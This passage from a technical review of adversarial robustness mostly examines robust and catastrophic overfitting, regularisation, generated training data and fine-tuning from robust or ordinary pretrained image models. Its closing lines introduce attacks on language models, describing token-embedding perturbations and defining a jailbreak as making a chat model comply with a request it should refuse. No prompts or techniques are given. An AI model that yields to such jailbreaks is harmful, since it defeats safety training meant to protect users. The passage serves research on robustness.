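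| Peak | 25.6 (47.8%) | 18.9 (38.7%) | 17.5 (31.3%) |
| End | 9.0 (42.5%) | 8.7 (34.1%) | 8.4 (28.1%) |

At a budget of 8/255, the average similarity between two classes fell from 0.28 at the peak (epoch 108 of 200) to 0.10 at the end. At 2/255, the similarity hardly changed and there was little overfitting. The researchers found the same decline on CIFAR-100, on a reduced version of ImageNet, with l2 attacks and in a vision transformer.

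Wei and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting gets worse as the budget rises to 8/255 and weakens beyond that. The falls in robust accuracy in the table do shrink, from 5.3 to 4.6 to 3.2 points. But the peaks are lower too, and each network lost a similar share of its peak robust accuracy (11%, 12% and 10%). The data therefore support the increase up to 8/255 better than the decline after it.

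The score also does not track robust accuracy throughout training. At a budget of 8/255, the score was higher at epoch 10 than at the end, but robust accuracy was 5.6 points lower at epoch 10. The loss of shared features could also be a by-product of memorising the training images, since the researchers did not test whether preserving those features alone would prevent the fall.

They support their explanation with a linear model of three classes, in which each class has a feature of its own and shares another with each of the other classes. All present features have mean μ and standard deviation σ. If λ is the strength of the weight penalty, minimising their loss gives the following weights, with any negative value replaced by zero:

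**weight of a class's own feature = (μ − 2ε) / λ**

**weight of a shared feature = (μ − σ/√π − 2ε) / λ**

If μ is 1 and σ is 0.5, training discards the shared features once the budget ε exceeds about 0.36, but keeps the other features until ε reaches 0.5. Wei and colleagues prove that giving the shared features some weight would improve robust accuracy. The model explains why a larger budget could suppress useful features, but not why a network would learn them and later drop them at the same budget, since gradient descent in this model would move their weight steadily from zero to its final value.

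### Hard examples and memorised noise

Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, offer an explanation based on particular training images. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with six methods and ten random seeds each, and examined all 60 at their peak robust accuracy. Every MobileNet-V2, a small network, failed on the same 8,979 of the 50,000 training images. The corresponding number was 5,217 for a ResNet18 and 1,559 for the largest wide residual network. Because networks from all ten seeds failed on these images, the random starting weights cannot be the main reason the images are hard.

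Lee and Chung call these images robustly unlearnable and argue that they cause robust overfitting. Once a network has learned the features it can represent, most images produce little gradient. The unlearnable ones still have a high loss, and the network can reduce it only by memorising noise specific to each image. An attacker can then exploit the network's sensitivity to that noise on new images.

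They prove this for a two-layer network that learns one robust feature but cannot represent another. The starting weights have standard deviation σ₀, the feature has strength α, the noise has standard deviation s, and there are N training examples with d values in each part of the input. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of updates needed for each stage is:

**to learn the feature: 1 / (ηα³σ₀)**

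**to memorise the noise: N / (ησ₀s³d^(3/2))**

These formulas link initialisation to training length. Halving the starting weights doubles both times, so it delays useful learning by the same factor as robust overfitting. The ratio of the two times is Nα³/(s³d^(3/2)), which does not depend on σ₀. Within the range the theorem covers, a larger training set delays memorisation without slowing the learning of the feature.

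In the model, memorising noise raises the error under attack to at least about one half, even on examples with the feature the network has learned, whereas real networks usually lose a few points of accuracy under attack. Lee and Chung also force the network to ignore the second feature and restrict the training attack to the part of the input that contains the signal.

The experiments replaced up to 20% of the learnable images in a CIFAR-10 training set with unlearnable ones, which tests the cause more directly than a correlation would. In plain adversarial training, the gap between robust accuracy on training and test data grew with the share of unlearnable images.

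They then studied distillation, in which one network, the student, learns to match the probabilities that another, the teacher, assigns to each class. Across five methods, students of a teacher that was very confident on the unlearnable images lost an average of 7.23 points of robust accuracy after their peak and finished at 40.68% under AutoAttack. Students of an uncertain teacher lost 0.53 points and finished at 50.59%. The two teachers differed in other ways too, but in a wider collection, teachers that were more uncertain on the unlearnable images tended to have more robust students, while teachers with higher robust accuracy generally had less robust ones.

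If the teacher is almost certain of one class, its probabilities are nearly the same as a single label. This qualifies Wei and colleagues' argument that probabilities preserve shared features better than single labels do.

Larger networks have far fewer unlearnable images, yet Rice and colleagues found a substantial fall at every width. The two results are compatible because the theorem allows a few such images to cause the damage, but the number of unlearnable images alone cannot predict the size of the fall. Some of the images may also have wrong or ambiguous labels. Ghiasi and colleagues inspected CIFAR-100 images that one of their networks had failed to fit in ordinary training and found many that were mislabelled or showed two objects.

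### Regularisation and data augmentation

Rice and colleagues tested several standard remedies for overfitting on a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. Each result uses the best setting they found for that remedy.

| Remedy | Peak robust accuracy (%) | Final robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 53.3 | 53.1 |
| Penalty on the absolute weights | 51.4 | 47.0 |
| Weight decay | 53.6 | 44.8 |
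| Cutout (hides a square of each image) | 53.3 | 51.2 |
| Mixup (blends pairs of images and labels) | 53.7 | 50.9 |
| 500,000 extra images | 59.8 | 52.9 |

The final figure for early stopping comes from the epoch chosen on the held-out images. None of the regularisation methods clearly improved the peak, and none prevented the fall as well as early stopping. Cutout and mixup reduced the fall to between two and three points. Strong regularisation could remove the fall, but the network then fitted the data too poorly to benefit.

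### Weight decay and schedule length

Ghiasi and colleagues found that weight decay could do more if its strength changed during training. Ordinary weight decay uses a fixed λ, so its pull on the weights can become much weaker or stronger than that of the loss gradient g. Their adaptive version sets

**λ = c × ‖g‖ / ‖θ‖**

at every update and smooths it slightly over time. The decay term λθ then has a length of about c‖g‖. With c = 0.022, it is always about 2.2% as long as the loss gradient.

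They trained wide residual networks for different numbers of epochs, using a cosine learning-rate schedule that spanned the whole run. The table shows robust accuracy (%) under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255. They searched for the best fixed λ for each schedule length but used the same c throughout.

| Epochs | CIFAR-10, fixed | CIFAR-10, adaptive | CIFAR-100, fixed | CIFAR-100, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
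| 50 | 48.0 | 49.5 | 25.1 | 26.4 |
| 100 | 46.6 | 51.2 | 23.4 | 26.7 |
| 200 | 45.7 | 50.0 | 22.2 | 26.4 |
| 300 | 44.5 | 48.8 | 22.3 | – |

The missing figure is one that the paper appears to have copied by mistake, because every entry in that row repeats the 200-epoch result.

With fixed weight decay, lengthening the schedule from 50 to 300 epochs lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.5 points. The researchers used early stopping, so choosing a good checkpoint from a long run did not fully replace a shorter schedule. One possible reason is that they chose checkpoints with a three-step PGD attack and may have picked the wrong epoch. Rice and colleagues found a similar effect when they extended one of their schedules from 200 to 300 epochs. That schedule raises the learning rate and then lowers it, and the longer version had lower peak and final robust accuracy.

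In the table, the advantage of adaptive weight decay on CIFAR-10 is 1.5 points after 50 epochs and 4.3 after 200, partly because the longer schedule harms the baseline. If each method uses its best schedule, the advantage is 3.2 points.

The advantage also depended on the attack budget. In separate CIFAR-10 runs, it was 0.5 points at 2/255, 2.3 at 4/255, 3.7 at 6/255, 4.9 at 8/255 and 3.7 at 16/255. This is roughly what one would expect if adaptive decay works by reducing robust overfitting, since Wei and colleagues found that such overfitting was also slight at 2/255.

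Adaptive decay produced much smaller weights, with an overall norm of 7.1 on CIFAR-10 compared with 35.6 under the best fixed decay. Batch normalisation cancels the scale of many of the weights, so the smaller norm may not be what makes the network robust. It could instead change how large each update is relative to the weights.

In another experiment on CIFAR-100, Ghiasi and colleagues combined adaptive decay with ASAM, an optimiser that looks for weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 11.0% with a 5-epoch schedule to 21.7% with 20 epochs and 29.3% with 50. For schedules from 100 to 300 epochs, it stayed between 29.3% and 29.9%. The regularisation had removed most of the harm from long training, but training beyond 50 epochs improved accuracy very little.

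### Weight averaging and weight perturbation

Another remedy is to average the weights over many training steps and use the average as the final network. This smooths out changes that individual batches cause late in training. Ghiasi and colleagues cite 2021 results by Rebuffi and colleagues, who trained for 400 epochs on CIFAR-100 with weight averaging and TRADES. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 28.75%, or 29.80% when they also pasted parts of images into one another. A network with the same architecture, trained for 200 epochs with fixed weight decay and without averaging or TRADES, reached 22.53%. A 400-epoch run therefore need not end with poor robustness, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of averaging.

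Adversarial weight perturbation perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs. Before each update, it temporarily changes the weights in a direction that raises the loss, then trains the network to do well despite that change. This favours weights that can change slightly without sharply raising the loss. In a comparison that Ghiasi and colleagues quote, the method raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.46% to 53.08% on CIFAR-10, but only from 24.76% to 25.16% on CIFAR-100. All the methods in that comparison trained for 100 epochs with settings chosen to limit robust overfitting, so it provides little evidence about how weight perturbation performs in a much longer run.

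### More steps or more distinct images

Adding data had a larger effect than any of the regularisers that Rice and colleagues tried. Training on 500,000 extra images, labelled by an ordinary classifier, raised the peak robust accuracy of a ResNet18 from 53.3% to 59.8%. Robust accuracy over the last five epochs averaged only 52.9%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. Rice and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the peak and this average to fluctuations between epochs, not to a steady decline.

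The number of updates and the number of distinct images are easy to confuse because an epoch count combines them. A network that trains for 2,000 epochs on 50,000 images processes 100 million images in total, seeing each distinct image 2,000 times. If it draws the same total from 50 million distinct images, it makes the same number of updates but sees each image only twice, so it has much less opportunity to memorise individual images. This agrees with Lee and Chung's formula, in which the time needed to memorise noise grows with the size of the training set.

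Researchers have since used generative models to produce training images in these quantities. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues added 100 million generated images to CIFAR-10 and reached about 66% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255. Wang, Pang and colleagues raised this to 70.69% in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023). They used a network of the same size and half as many images, but a better generator, so image quality matters as well as quantity.

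*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) examined how robust accuracy depends on network size, the amount of data and the quality of generated images. The best network in the study reached about 74% robust accuracy. The study found that earlier record-holding networks had used more computing power than their accuracy required, because it was divided poorly between network size and data. Using scaling laws, the researchers predict that robust accuracy will level off at around 90%. They estimate a similar limit for people, since some attacks alter an image so much that its original label no longer fits.

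MeanSparse reached 75.28% later in 2024 by modifying a trained network instead of training it longer. It replaces activations close to their average with that average, which removes the gradient at those points. AutoAttack alone is therefore weaker evidence for this result than for results from ordinary adversarial training.

Long training can therefore coincide with large gains in robustness when the number of distinct images grows with it. The records do not isolate the effect of training length, because the networks, generators and number of images also changed. Isolating it would require varying the number of updates with a fixed set of images, then varying the number of images with a fixed number of updates.

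### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training takes a lot of compute because a ten-step attack needs ten gradient calculations for every update, plus one for the update itself. Single-step training needs only two, but it can fail suddenly through catastrophic overfitting, in which robust accuracy under PGD drops to nearly zero within a few epochs or less.

The failure is possible because single-step training checks the loss at only one point for each image. Suppose the network's margin is 1 at the original image, −1 after moving 4/255 along the attack direction, and 1 again after moving 8/255. An attack with a single step of 8/255 skips the vulnerable region, so the network appears robust. PGD with steps of 2/255 finds an adversarial example after two steps. Training can therefore reduce its loss by making the network highly curved instead of resistant throughout the budget.

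Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, describes how this collapse can reinforce itself. Some single-step attacks produce what Lin calls abnormal adversarial examples, which lower the loss instead of raising it. Training on them distorts the decision boundary further, and the distorted boundary leads to more of them. Suppressing these examples can prevent the collapse.

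Lin also describes the problem as a shortcut, in which the network learns to defeat the single-step attack without becoming robust. Changing the weights slightly during training can disrupt this shortcut. A third explanation in the thesis is that memorising particular training patterns too heavily causes ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting. These explanations are compatible, since a network could memorise a pattern that serves as a shortcut.

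Wei and colleagues connect the collapse to their theory because their measure of shared features fell to 2.1 when the collapse occurred. This is weak evidence about the cause, because they compute the measure on adversarial examples, and the network gets nearly all of those wrong after the collapse. One would expect a disrupted pattern of features whatever the cause.

Both the attack and the length of the schedule affect when the collapse occurs. In one of Lin's experiments, which used a large budget of 16/255, it occurred at the ninth epoch. Rice and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 and found that a step size of 10/255, which earlier researchers had recommended for short schedules, eventually caused a collapse when they trained to convergence with their standard schedule. Reducing the step size to 7/255 prevented it.

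Preventing the collapse did not prevent robust overfitting. With the smaller step, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from a peak of 46.3% to 40.2% after 200 epochs. A 50-epoch schedule that raised the learning rate and then lowered it to zero ended at 46.8%, slightly above the peak of the longer run. Rice and colleagues had to choose the length of this schedule carefully, because fewer epochs left the network undertrained and more led to robust overfitting.

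Running PGD on a batch of training images can reveal catastrophic overfitting, because the network fails against this stronger attack even on images it has trained on. A researcher who tested only with the single-step attack could miss this failure and conclude that longer training had made the network more robust. Detecting robust overfitting requires held-out images, because robust accuracy on the training images is still improving.

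## Experiments that start from pretrained weights

A network that starts from pretrained weights has been trained on more images and for more updates than one that starts from random weights, and its pretraining may have been adversarial. Any of these differences could explain a gap in robustness between the two. It is more informative to compare two pretrained networks with the same architecture, only one of which was pretrained adversarially.

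Fine-tuning then continues training on a new task. This task usually has different classes, so the network needs a new last layer, the linear head, which normally starts from random weights.

### Adversarial pretraining

In an early experiment, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (*Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*) adversarially trained a wide residual network on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with the images shrunk to CIFAR size, then fine-tuned it adversarially for five epochs at a low learning rate. Under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255, its robust accuracy was 57.4% on CIFAR-10 and 33.5% on CIFAR-100. Networks trained adversarially from random weights for 100 epochs reached 45.8% and 24.3%. Clean accuracy was almost the same for pretrained and random initialisation.

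The baseline was weaker than it needed to be. On CIFAR-10, it correctly classified all its adversarial training images but only 45.8% of the adversarial test images, which is typical of robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues later reached 57.7% under a 20-step attack with early stopping and no pretraining. The comparison is rough because the networks and settings differed, but it suggests that much of the 11.6-point gain on CIFAR-10 came from avoiding robust overfitting, since five epochs at a low learning rate leave little time for it.

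Two further results are better evidence that robust features carry over to a new task. When Hendrycks and colleagues froze the pretrained network and adversarially trained only a new linear head, robust accuracy was 46.6% on CIFAR-10 and 26.1% on CIFAR-100, slightly above the baseline. In a test with a smaller network, removing 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10 from the pretraining data lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, so the network didn't depend on having seen similar objects.

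The kind of pretraining mattered. Pretraining without an attack gave no substantial robustness, and neither did pretraining against an attack that steers each image towards a particular wrong class.

### Robust and ordinary starting weights

Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, compared robust and ordinary pretrained weights directly. They used two image transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B. Each came in a version trained on ordinary ImageNet images and a version trained against a three-step PGD attack with a budget of 4/255. The researchers then fine-tuned both versions adversarially, with seven-step PGD and a budget of 8/255, in six ways:

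- **Full fine-tuning** changes every weight.
- **Adapter** inserts small trainable modules into each layer and freezes the rest.
- **LoRA** adds a trainable low-rank matrix to some of the frozen weight matrices. With a rank of 16, a matrix with 768 rows and columns needs 24,576 new values, about 4% of its original number.
- **Bias** changes only the bias terms.
- **Visual prompt tuning** adds ten trainable vectors to the input of each layer.
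- **Linear probing** freezes the whole pretrained network.

All six also train the linear head. The middle four are called parameter-efficient because they change only a small share of the weights. The table shows robust accuracy (%) for Swin-B under ten-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. Caltech256 is a collection of photographs in 257 varied classes.

| Fine-tuning method | CIFAR-10, ordinary start | CIFAR-10, robust start | Caltech256, ordinary start | Caltech256, robust start |
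|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 51.8 | 59.1 | 34.8 | 49.1 |
| Adapter | 32.8 | 55.7 | 10.3 | 52.7 |
| LoRA | 47.7 | 56.9 | 0.3 | 50.3 |
| Bias | 35.0 | 56.9 | 1.4 | 52.4 |
| Visual prompt tuning | 35.1 | 57.4 | 18.4 | 53.1 |
| Linear probing | 1.6 | 37.3 | 0.6 | 54.5 |

The robust start was better in every row, but by how much depended on how much the network could change. Linear probing from an ordinary start leaves almost no robustness, because the head receives only the frozen network's features. If an attacker can change those features at will, no choice of head can make the network robust.

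Full fine-tuning depends much less on the initial weights. With ViT-B on CIFAR-10, it reached 50.5% from ordinary weights and 51.6% from robust ones, a gap of 1.2 points before rounding. On Caltech256, which has 14,649 training images compared with CIFAR-10's 50,000, the gap was 10.8 points. These results support the claim by Hua and colleagues that robust pretraining is necessary for parameter-efficient methods, but not for full fine-tuning on a large dataset.

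Some of the lowest figures come from runs where training failed, which is a different problem from a lack of robustness. With LoRA and an ordinary start, Swin-B classified only 0.3% of unaltered Caltech256 images correctly, about the same as guessing among 257 classes. A better learning rate or a gentler start to adversarial training might have prevented this.

Pretraining on a larger dataset did not make up for the lack of adversarial examples during pretraining. The researchers also fine-tuned a ViT-B from CLIP, which was trained on a very large collection of images and captions. With full fine-tuning, its robust accuracy was 45.3% on CIFAR-10 and 5.3% on Caltech256, both lower than when starting from ordinary ImageNet weights.

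### The starting weights of the linear head

On Caltech256, linear probing from the robust start beat full fine-tuning, although it changed far fewer weights. One likely reason is that the random head damages the robust features at the start of full fine-tuning. For cross-entropy, the gradient that reaches the features h is

**∂L/∂h = Wᵀ(p − y)**

where W contains the head's weights, p the predicted probabilities and y a vector with a one for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. If W is random, the first updates push the features in directions that have nothing to do with the task.

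Hua and colleagues therefore proposed training the head before anything else, in a method they call robust linear initialisation:

1. Freeze the robust pretrained network and train only the linear head adversarially.
2. Keep that head as the new starting point and continue adversarial training with full fine-tuning or a parameter-efficient method. Any added modules start at values that leave the network's output unchanged.

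Across five datasets and four fine-tuning methods, this raised clean accuracy by an average of 3.88 points and robust accuracy under ten-step PGD by 2.44 points. With full fine-tuning alone, average robust accuracy rose from 40.0% to 46.3%, but two thirds of that gain came from Stanford Dogs, a dataset of 120 breeds. Robust accuracy rose by 20.8 points on Stanford Dogs, 6.3 on Caltech256, and less than two on each of the other three datasets.

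Stanford Dogs is an unusually favourable test because its images come from ImageNet. The pretrained network had probably learned these breeds already, and may have trained on some of the test images. Linear probing alone gave a robust accuracy of 45.5%, and full fine-tuning afterwards raised it only to 45.6%. On this dataset, the new head helped mainly by preventing full fine-tuning from damaging the features the network had already learned.

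The results also depend on the attack. The table shows robust accuracy (%) on Stanford Dogs, with a budget of 8/255 for both attacks.

| Fine-tuning method | Starting head | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Random | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Full fine-tuning | Trained | 45.6 | 30.9 |
| Linear probing | Random | 45.5 | 30.9 |
| Adapter | Random | 42.2 | 36.3 |
| Adapter | Trained | 47.1 | 37.0 |
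| LoRA | Random | 39.2 | 32.4 |
| LoRA | Trained | 46.8 | 38.4 |

In full fine-tuning, the gain from a trained head falls from 20.8 points under PGD to 10.8 under AutoAttack. Full fine-tuning with a trained head is more robust than Adapter with a random head under PGD, but less robust under AutoAttack. The researchers suggest that linear probing inherits its robustness from pretraining, which used a budget of only 4/255. At that smaller budget, full fine-tuning reached 73.5% under AutoAttack with a trained head and 42.5% with a random one.

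Training the head on unaltered images gives part of the benefit of training it adversarially and takes much less computation. With full fine-tuning on Caltech256, robust accuracy under PGD was 49.1% with a random head, 52.9% with a head trained on unaltered images and 55.4% with an adversarially trained head. On CIFAR-10, the three figures were 59.1%, 59.3% and 60.9%.

### Raising the budget gradually

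Public collections of pretrained models contain far more ordinary networks than robust ones, so making ordinary starting weights work better would be useful. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, found that adversarial fine-tuning from ordinary weights often prevents the network from learning the new task. They fully fine-tuned six ordinary pretrained networks for 50 epochs on each of five small datasets.

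Ordinary fine-tuning raises clean accuracy from the first epoch. With a fixed attack budget of 4/255, clean accuracy stayed below 5% until about epoch 10 on Caltech256, about epoch 25 on Stanford Cars (196 car models) and some time after epoch 30 on Aircraft (100 similar aircraft types). By epoch 30, the cosine schedule has reduced the learning rate to about a third of its peak, so the network is unlikely to catch up. A longer run might have narrowed the gap.

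The researchers' remedy changes the training budget from epoch to epoch. If ε is the final budget and t is the epoch, the budget is

- **0** before epoch 12,
- **ε × (t − 12)/25** from epoch 12 to epoch 37,
- **ε** from epoch 37 onwards.

If the final budget is 4/255, the network trains against perturbations of 1.6/255 at epoch 22, so it learns the task before it trains against the full attack.

The table shows clean and robust accuracy (%) for ConvNeXt-Base, a convolutional network, at a budget of 4/255. Ngnawé and colleagues measured robust accuracy with ten steps of Auto-PGD.

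| Dataset | Ordinary start, fixed budget | Ordinary start, gradual budget | Robust start, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 7.6 clean, 4.5 robust | 78.4 clean, 38.0 robust | 78.3 clean, 62.0 robust |
| Stanford Cars | 69.6 clean, 43.2 robust | 88.9 clean, 57.7 robust | 86.1 clean, 68.4 robust |
| Caltech256 | 83.3 clean, 61.5 robust | 89.4 clean, 61.5 robust | 85.2 clean, 67.1 robust |

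On Aircraft, the network that started from ordinary weights failed completely without the gradual budget. With it, the network matched the clean accuracy of the one that started from robust weights, but its robust accuracy was 24 points lower. The ordinary network had also been pretrained on more data, since it used a larger version of ImageNet as well as the standard one. A good schedule therefore makes up for an ordinary start in clean accuracy, but only partly in robustness.

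The gradual budget gave higher robust accuracy than the fixed budget in 21 of the 30 combinations of network and dataset at 4/255, and in 27 at 8/255. Most of the exceptions were on Caltech256 and Stanford Dogs, where the network had learned the task even with a fixed budget. For Swin-B on Stanford Dogs at 4/255, the gradual budget raised clean accuracy from 61.9% to 72.7% but lowered robust accuracy from 26.9% to 24.3%.

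The researchers summarise such trade-offs with a measure called expected robustness, the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target. It rose from 44.2% to 48.5% in the same example. High clean accuracy raises this average, so an increase doesn't imply better resistance to an attacker who always uses the full budget.

The attack was fairly weak, but switching to AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of the gradually trained Swin-B networks by only 0.6 to 1.2 points on Aircraft and Stanford Cars. The researchers did not repeat this check on the other networks.

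The gradual budget is less useful when the network is already robust. For ConvNeXt-Base on Aircraft, it raised clean accuracy from 78.3% to 80.2% but lowered robust accuracy from 62.0% to 49.7%. Training without an attack in the early epochs probably removed some of the network's initial robustness.

### When an ordinary start can win

The broadest comparison is the benchmark in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* by Heuillet, Bhagwatkar and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks on six small datasets, using either the usual cross-entropy on attacked images or TRADES as the adversarial loss. Every training attack had a fixed budget of 4/255.

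The best starting weights depended on how much the network trained afterwards. The researchers ranked the results separately for each fine-tuning method, and the table shows how networks that started from robust weights ranked.

| Fine-tuning method | Places taken by robust starts | Best network's average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, 5 epochs | First, second and third | 41 |
| Linear probing, 50 epochs | First, second and third | 43 |
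| Full fine-tuning, 50 epochs | Ninth at best | 66 |

The best model after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning was a ConvNeXt-Base with ordinary pretraining on a large version of ImageNet. This fits the idea that the starting weights matter less when training is long and updates the whole network. That idea also helps explain why Hendrycks and colleagues gained little from ordinary pretraining with five epochs of fine-tuning, while Hua and colleagues found almost no gap for ViT-B after 20 epochs of full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10.

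However, the ranking combines clean accuracy, accuracy under common image corruptions such as blur and snow, and accuracy under l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks. Two of these five measurements do not measure adversarial robustness, so a network that starts from ordinary pretrained weights could rank above one that starts from robust weights and still be easier to attack. The pretraining data also differed, since the robust networks had trained only on standard ImageNet.

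The attacks may also have been weaker than standard AutoAttack. Heuillet and colleagues describe cycling through the perturbation methods from one test image to the next. If they applied only one of AutoAttack's four attacks to each image, the measured robust accuracies are too high, and by different amounts for different networks.

Even so, fixed-budget fine-tuning from ordinary weights worked much better here than the failures Ngnawé and colleagues reported suggest. The training objective may explain part of the difference. TRADES includes a term for unaltered images, so the network can start learning the task even when the attack succeeds. Heuillet and colleagues also tuned separate learning rates for the head and the rest of the network, which could let a randomly initialised head learn before the pretrained features change much. Neither team isolated these effects.

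The benchmark also suggests changing the loss between robust pretraining and fine-tuning. On five of the six datasets, the best robustly pretrained network used a different loss for fine-tuning than for pretraining. But robust pretraining always used the usual adversarial loss, so changing the loss always meant switching to TRADES, which did better overall anyway.

Most of these robust networks came from *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023). Only five of the 40 starting points were robust, and none of those five was a small network, so the benchmark covers ordinary pretraining much more thoroughly than robust pretraining.

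Taken together, the experiments suggest that a robust start matters most in four situations:

- Fine-tuning is short.
- Most of the weights stay frozen.
- The new dataset is small or its classes are hard to tell apart.
- The training budget is large from the first epoch.

Each of these makes it harder for the network to learn robust features during fine-tuning. The budget has the clearest effect when fine-tuning starts from ordinary pretrained weights. When Ngnawé and colleagues raised the fixed budget from 4/255 to 8/255, the clean accuracy of ConvNeXt-Base fell from 69.6% to 5.3% on Stanford Cars, but only from 83.3% to 59.9% on Caltech256.

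### Ordinary training after adversarial training

If starting weights had a permanent effect, a robust network should stay robust after further training on unaltered images. Hua and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their robust networks on such images. The table shows the networks' robust accuracy (%) afterwards under ten-step PGD with a budget of 8/255.

| Weights trained | Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | Swin-B, Caltech256 | ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | ViT-B, Caltech256 |
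|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.9 | 0.2 | 9.6 | 6.4 |
| LoRA matrices and head | 13.5 | 1.5 | 21.6 | 6.5 |
| Bias terms and head | 7.1 | 0.8 | 9.4 | 4.1 |
| Head only | 21.9 | 47.1 | 19.9 | 32.7 |

Full fine-tuning removed nearly all the robustness of Swin-B. Training only the bias terms and the head still left less than 10%, even though this changes few weights. Keeping the features fixed helped most on Caltech256. Training only the head without an attack kept robust accuracy at 47.1%, compared with 54.5% when the head was trained adversarially.

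In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) tested which layers a network's robustness depends on. They took adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, divided them into 17 blocks, gave the last few blocks new random weights and retrained only those on unaltered images. Retraining only the last few blocks slightly raised robust accuracy under 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. As they retrained more blocks, robust accuracy suddenly dropped. The robustness therefore depended mainly on the features that the earlier layers compute.

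Frozen robust features also helped on new classes, though the networks lost some robustness. The table shows results under the same attack for networks whose new head was trained on unaltered images. The last two rows use CIFAR-100 split into two sets of 50 classes.

| Pretraining data | New task | Clean accuracy, robust start (%) | Robust accuracy, robust start (%) | Robust accuracy, ordinary start (%) |
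|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 72.1 | 17.7 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 41.6 | 11.6 | 0.0 |
| Half of CIFAR-100 | The other half | 58.5 | 15.9 | 0.0 |
| Half of CIFAR-100 | The same half | 65.0 | 25.2 | 0.0 |

Robustness carried over best when the classes stayed the same. However, ordinary initialisation gave higher clean accuracy every time, for example 83.1% instead of 72.1% on CIFAR-10.

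Shafahi and colleagues repeated the test with a robust network pretrained on ImageNet, using a budget of 5/255. With its features frozen and a new head trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set, the network reached 22.7% robust accuracy, while adversarial training from random weights on the same data reached 53.1%. When only a few images per class were available, freezing the features gave higher clean and robust accuracy than adversarial fine-tuning.

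The researchers also retrained whole robust networks on unaltered images, but the networks did not always stay robust. To prevent this, they changed the training objective using methods from lifelong learning, which aims to stop a network from forgetting an earlier task while it learns a new one. These methods raised the clean accuracy of a robust CIFAR-100 network by about two points while preserving its robustness.

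Features can also change as adversarial training continues. The neural tangent kernel describes how strongly an update on one input affects the output for another, and it stays constant under lazy training. *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023) points out that earlier studies examined this kernel only early in adversarial training, and that it can keep changing after that. A network's features early in adversarial training may therefore not reliably predict its final features.

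### Starting adversarial training late

The opposite order, ordinary training followed by adversarial training, would save computing time. In a 200-epoch run with a ten-step attack, training without the attack for the first 50 epochs would cut gradient calculations by about 23%.

*Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs* tests this idea with networks that start from random weights. The method trains on unaltered images until a chosen epoch, then switches to PGD examples. The paper reports that test accuracy was often better than with adversarial training throughout, and that accuracy under attack rose more when the learning rate fell at epoch 100. Its explanation is that early adversarial examples have little relevance to the final network, so training on them wastes effort and can lead to overfitting.

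A sudden switch during fine-tuning can be disastrous. Ngnawé and colleagues varied the timing while fine-tuning an ordinary Swin-B on Stanford Cars for 50 epochs, with a final perturbation budget of 4/255.

| Epochs without an attack | Full budget from epoch | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60.2 | 31.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 64.2 | 29.5 |
| 5 | 25 | 81.1 | 48.6 |
| 12 | 12 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
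| 12 | 37 | 84.7 | 43.2 |
| 25 | 25 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 25 | 37 | 84.0 | 39.5 |
| 25 | 50 | 84.3 | 24.8 |

When the full attack began suddenly at epoch 12 or 25, accuracy fell to about chance and never recovered. When the attack budget rose gradually from the same epochs, clean accuracy stayed near 84%. The researchers found that ordinary fine-tuning lowers the loss on unaltered images but raises the loss under attack. Training after a sudden switch therefore starts with a very high loss, and the large updates that follow could destroy what the network has learned.

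Increasing the attack budget gradually avoids the collapse, but waiting too long to increase it still reduces robustness. The best robust accuracy in the table, 48.6%, came from training without an attack for five epochs and reaching the full budget at epoch 25. When the budget started to rise only at epoch 25 and reached its full value at the end of training, robust accuracy was 24.8%, although clean accuracy was about three points higher.

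Differences in the training setup could explain why a sudden switch worked in one study and failed in the other. The networks that started from random weights switched before the learning rate fell, so they could still change a lot afterwards. The fine-tuned networks had 50 epochs on a dataset with only a few thousand training images, and their learning rate was already falling.

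## Evidence from language models

An attacker can alter a language model's input text, for example by rewording a request or adding tokens (words or pieces of words). An attacker with access to the model's internals can also alter the token embeddings directly. Attacks on embeddings limit the norm of the change, as attacks on images do, but the altered embeddings usually match no real text. Attacks on text more often limit the number of added tokens, attempts or calculations.

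An attack on a text classifier succeeds if it makes the classifier predict the wrong label, whereas a jailbreak succeeds if it makes a chat model comply with a request it should refuse. Resistance to jailbreaks therefore depends heavily on safety training.

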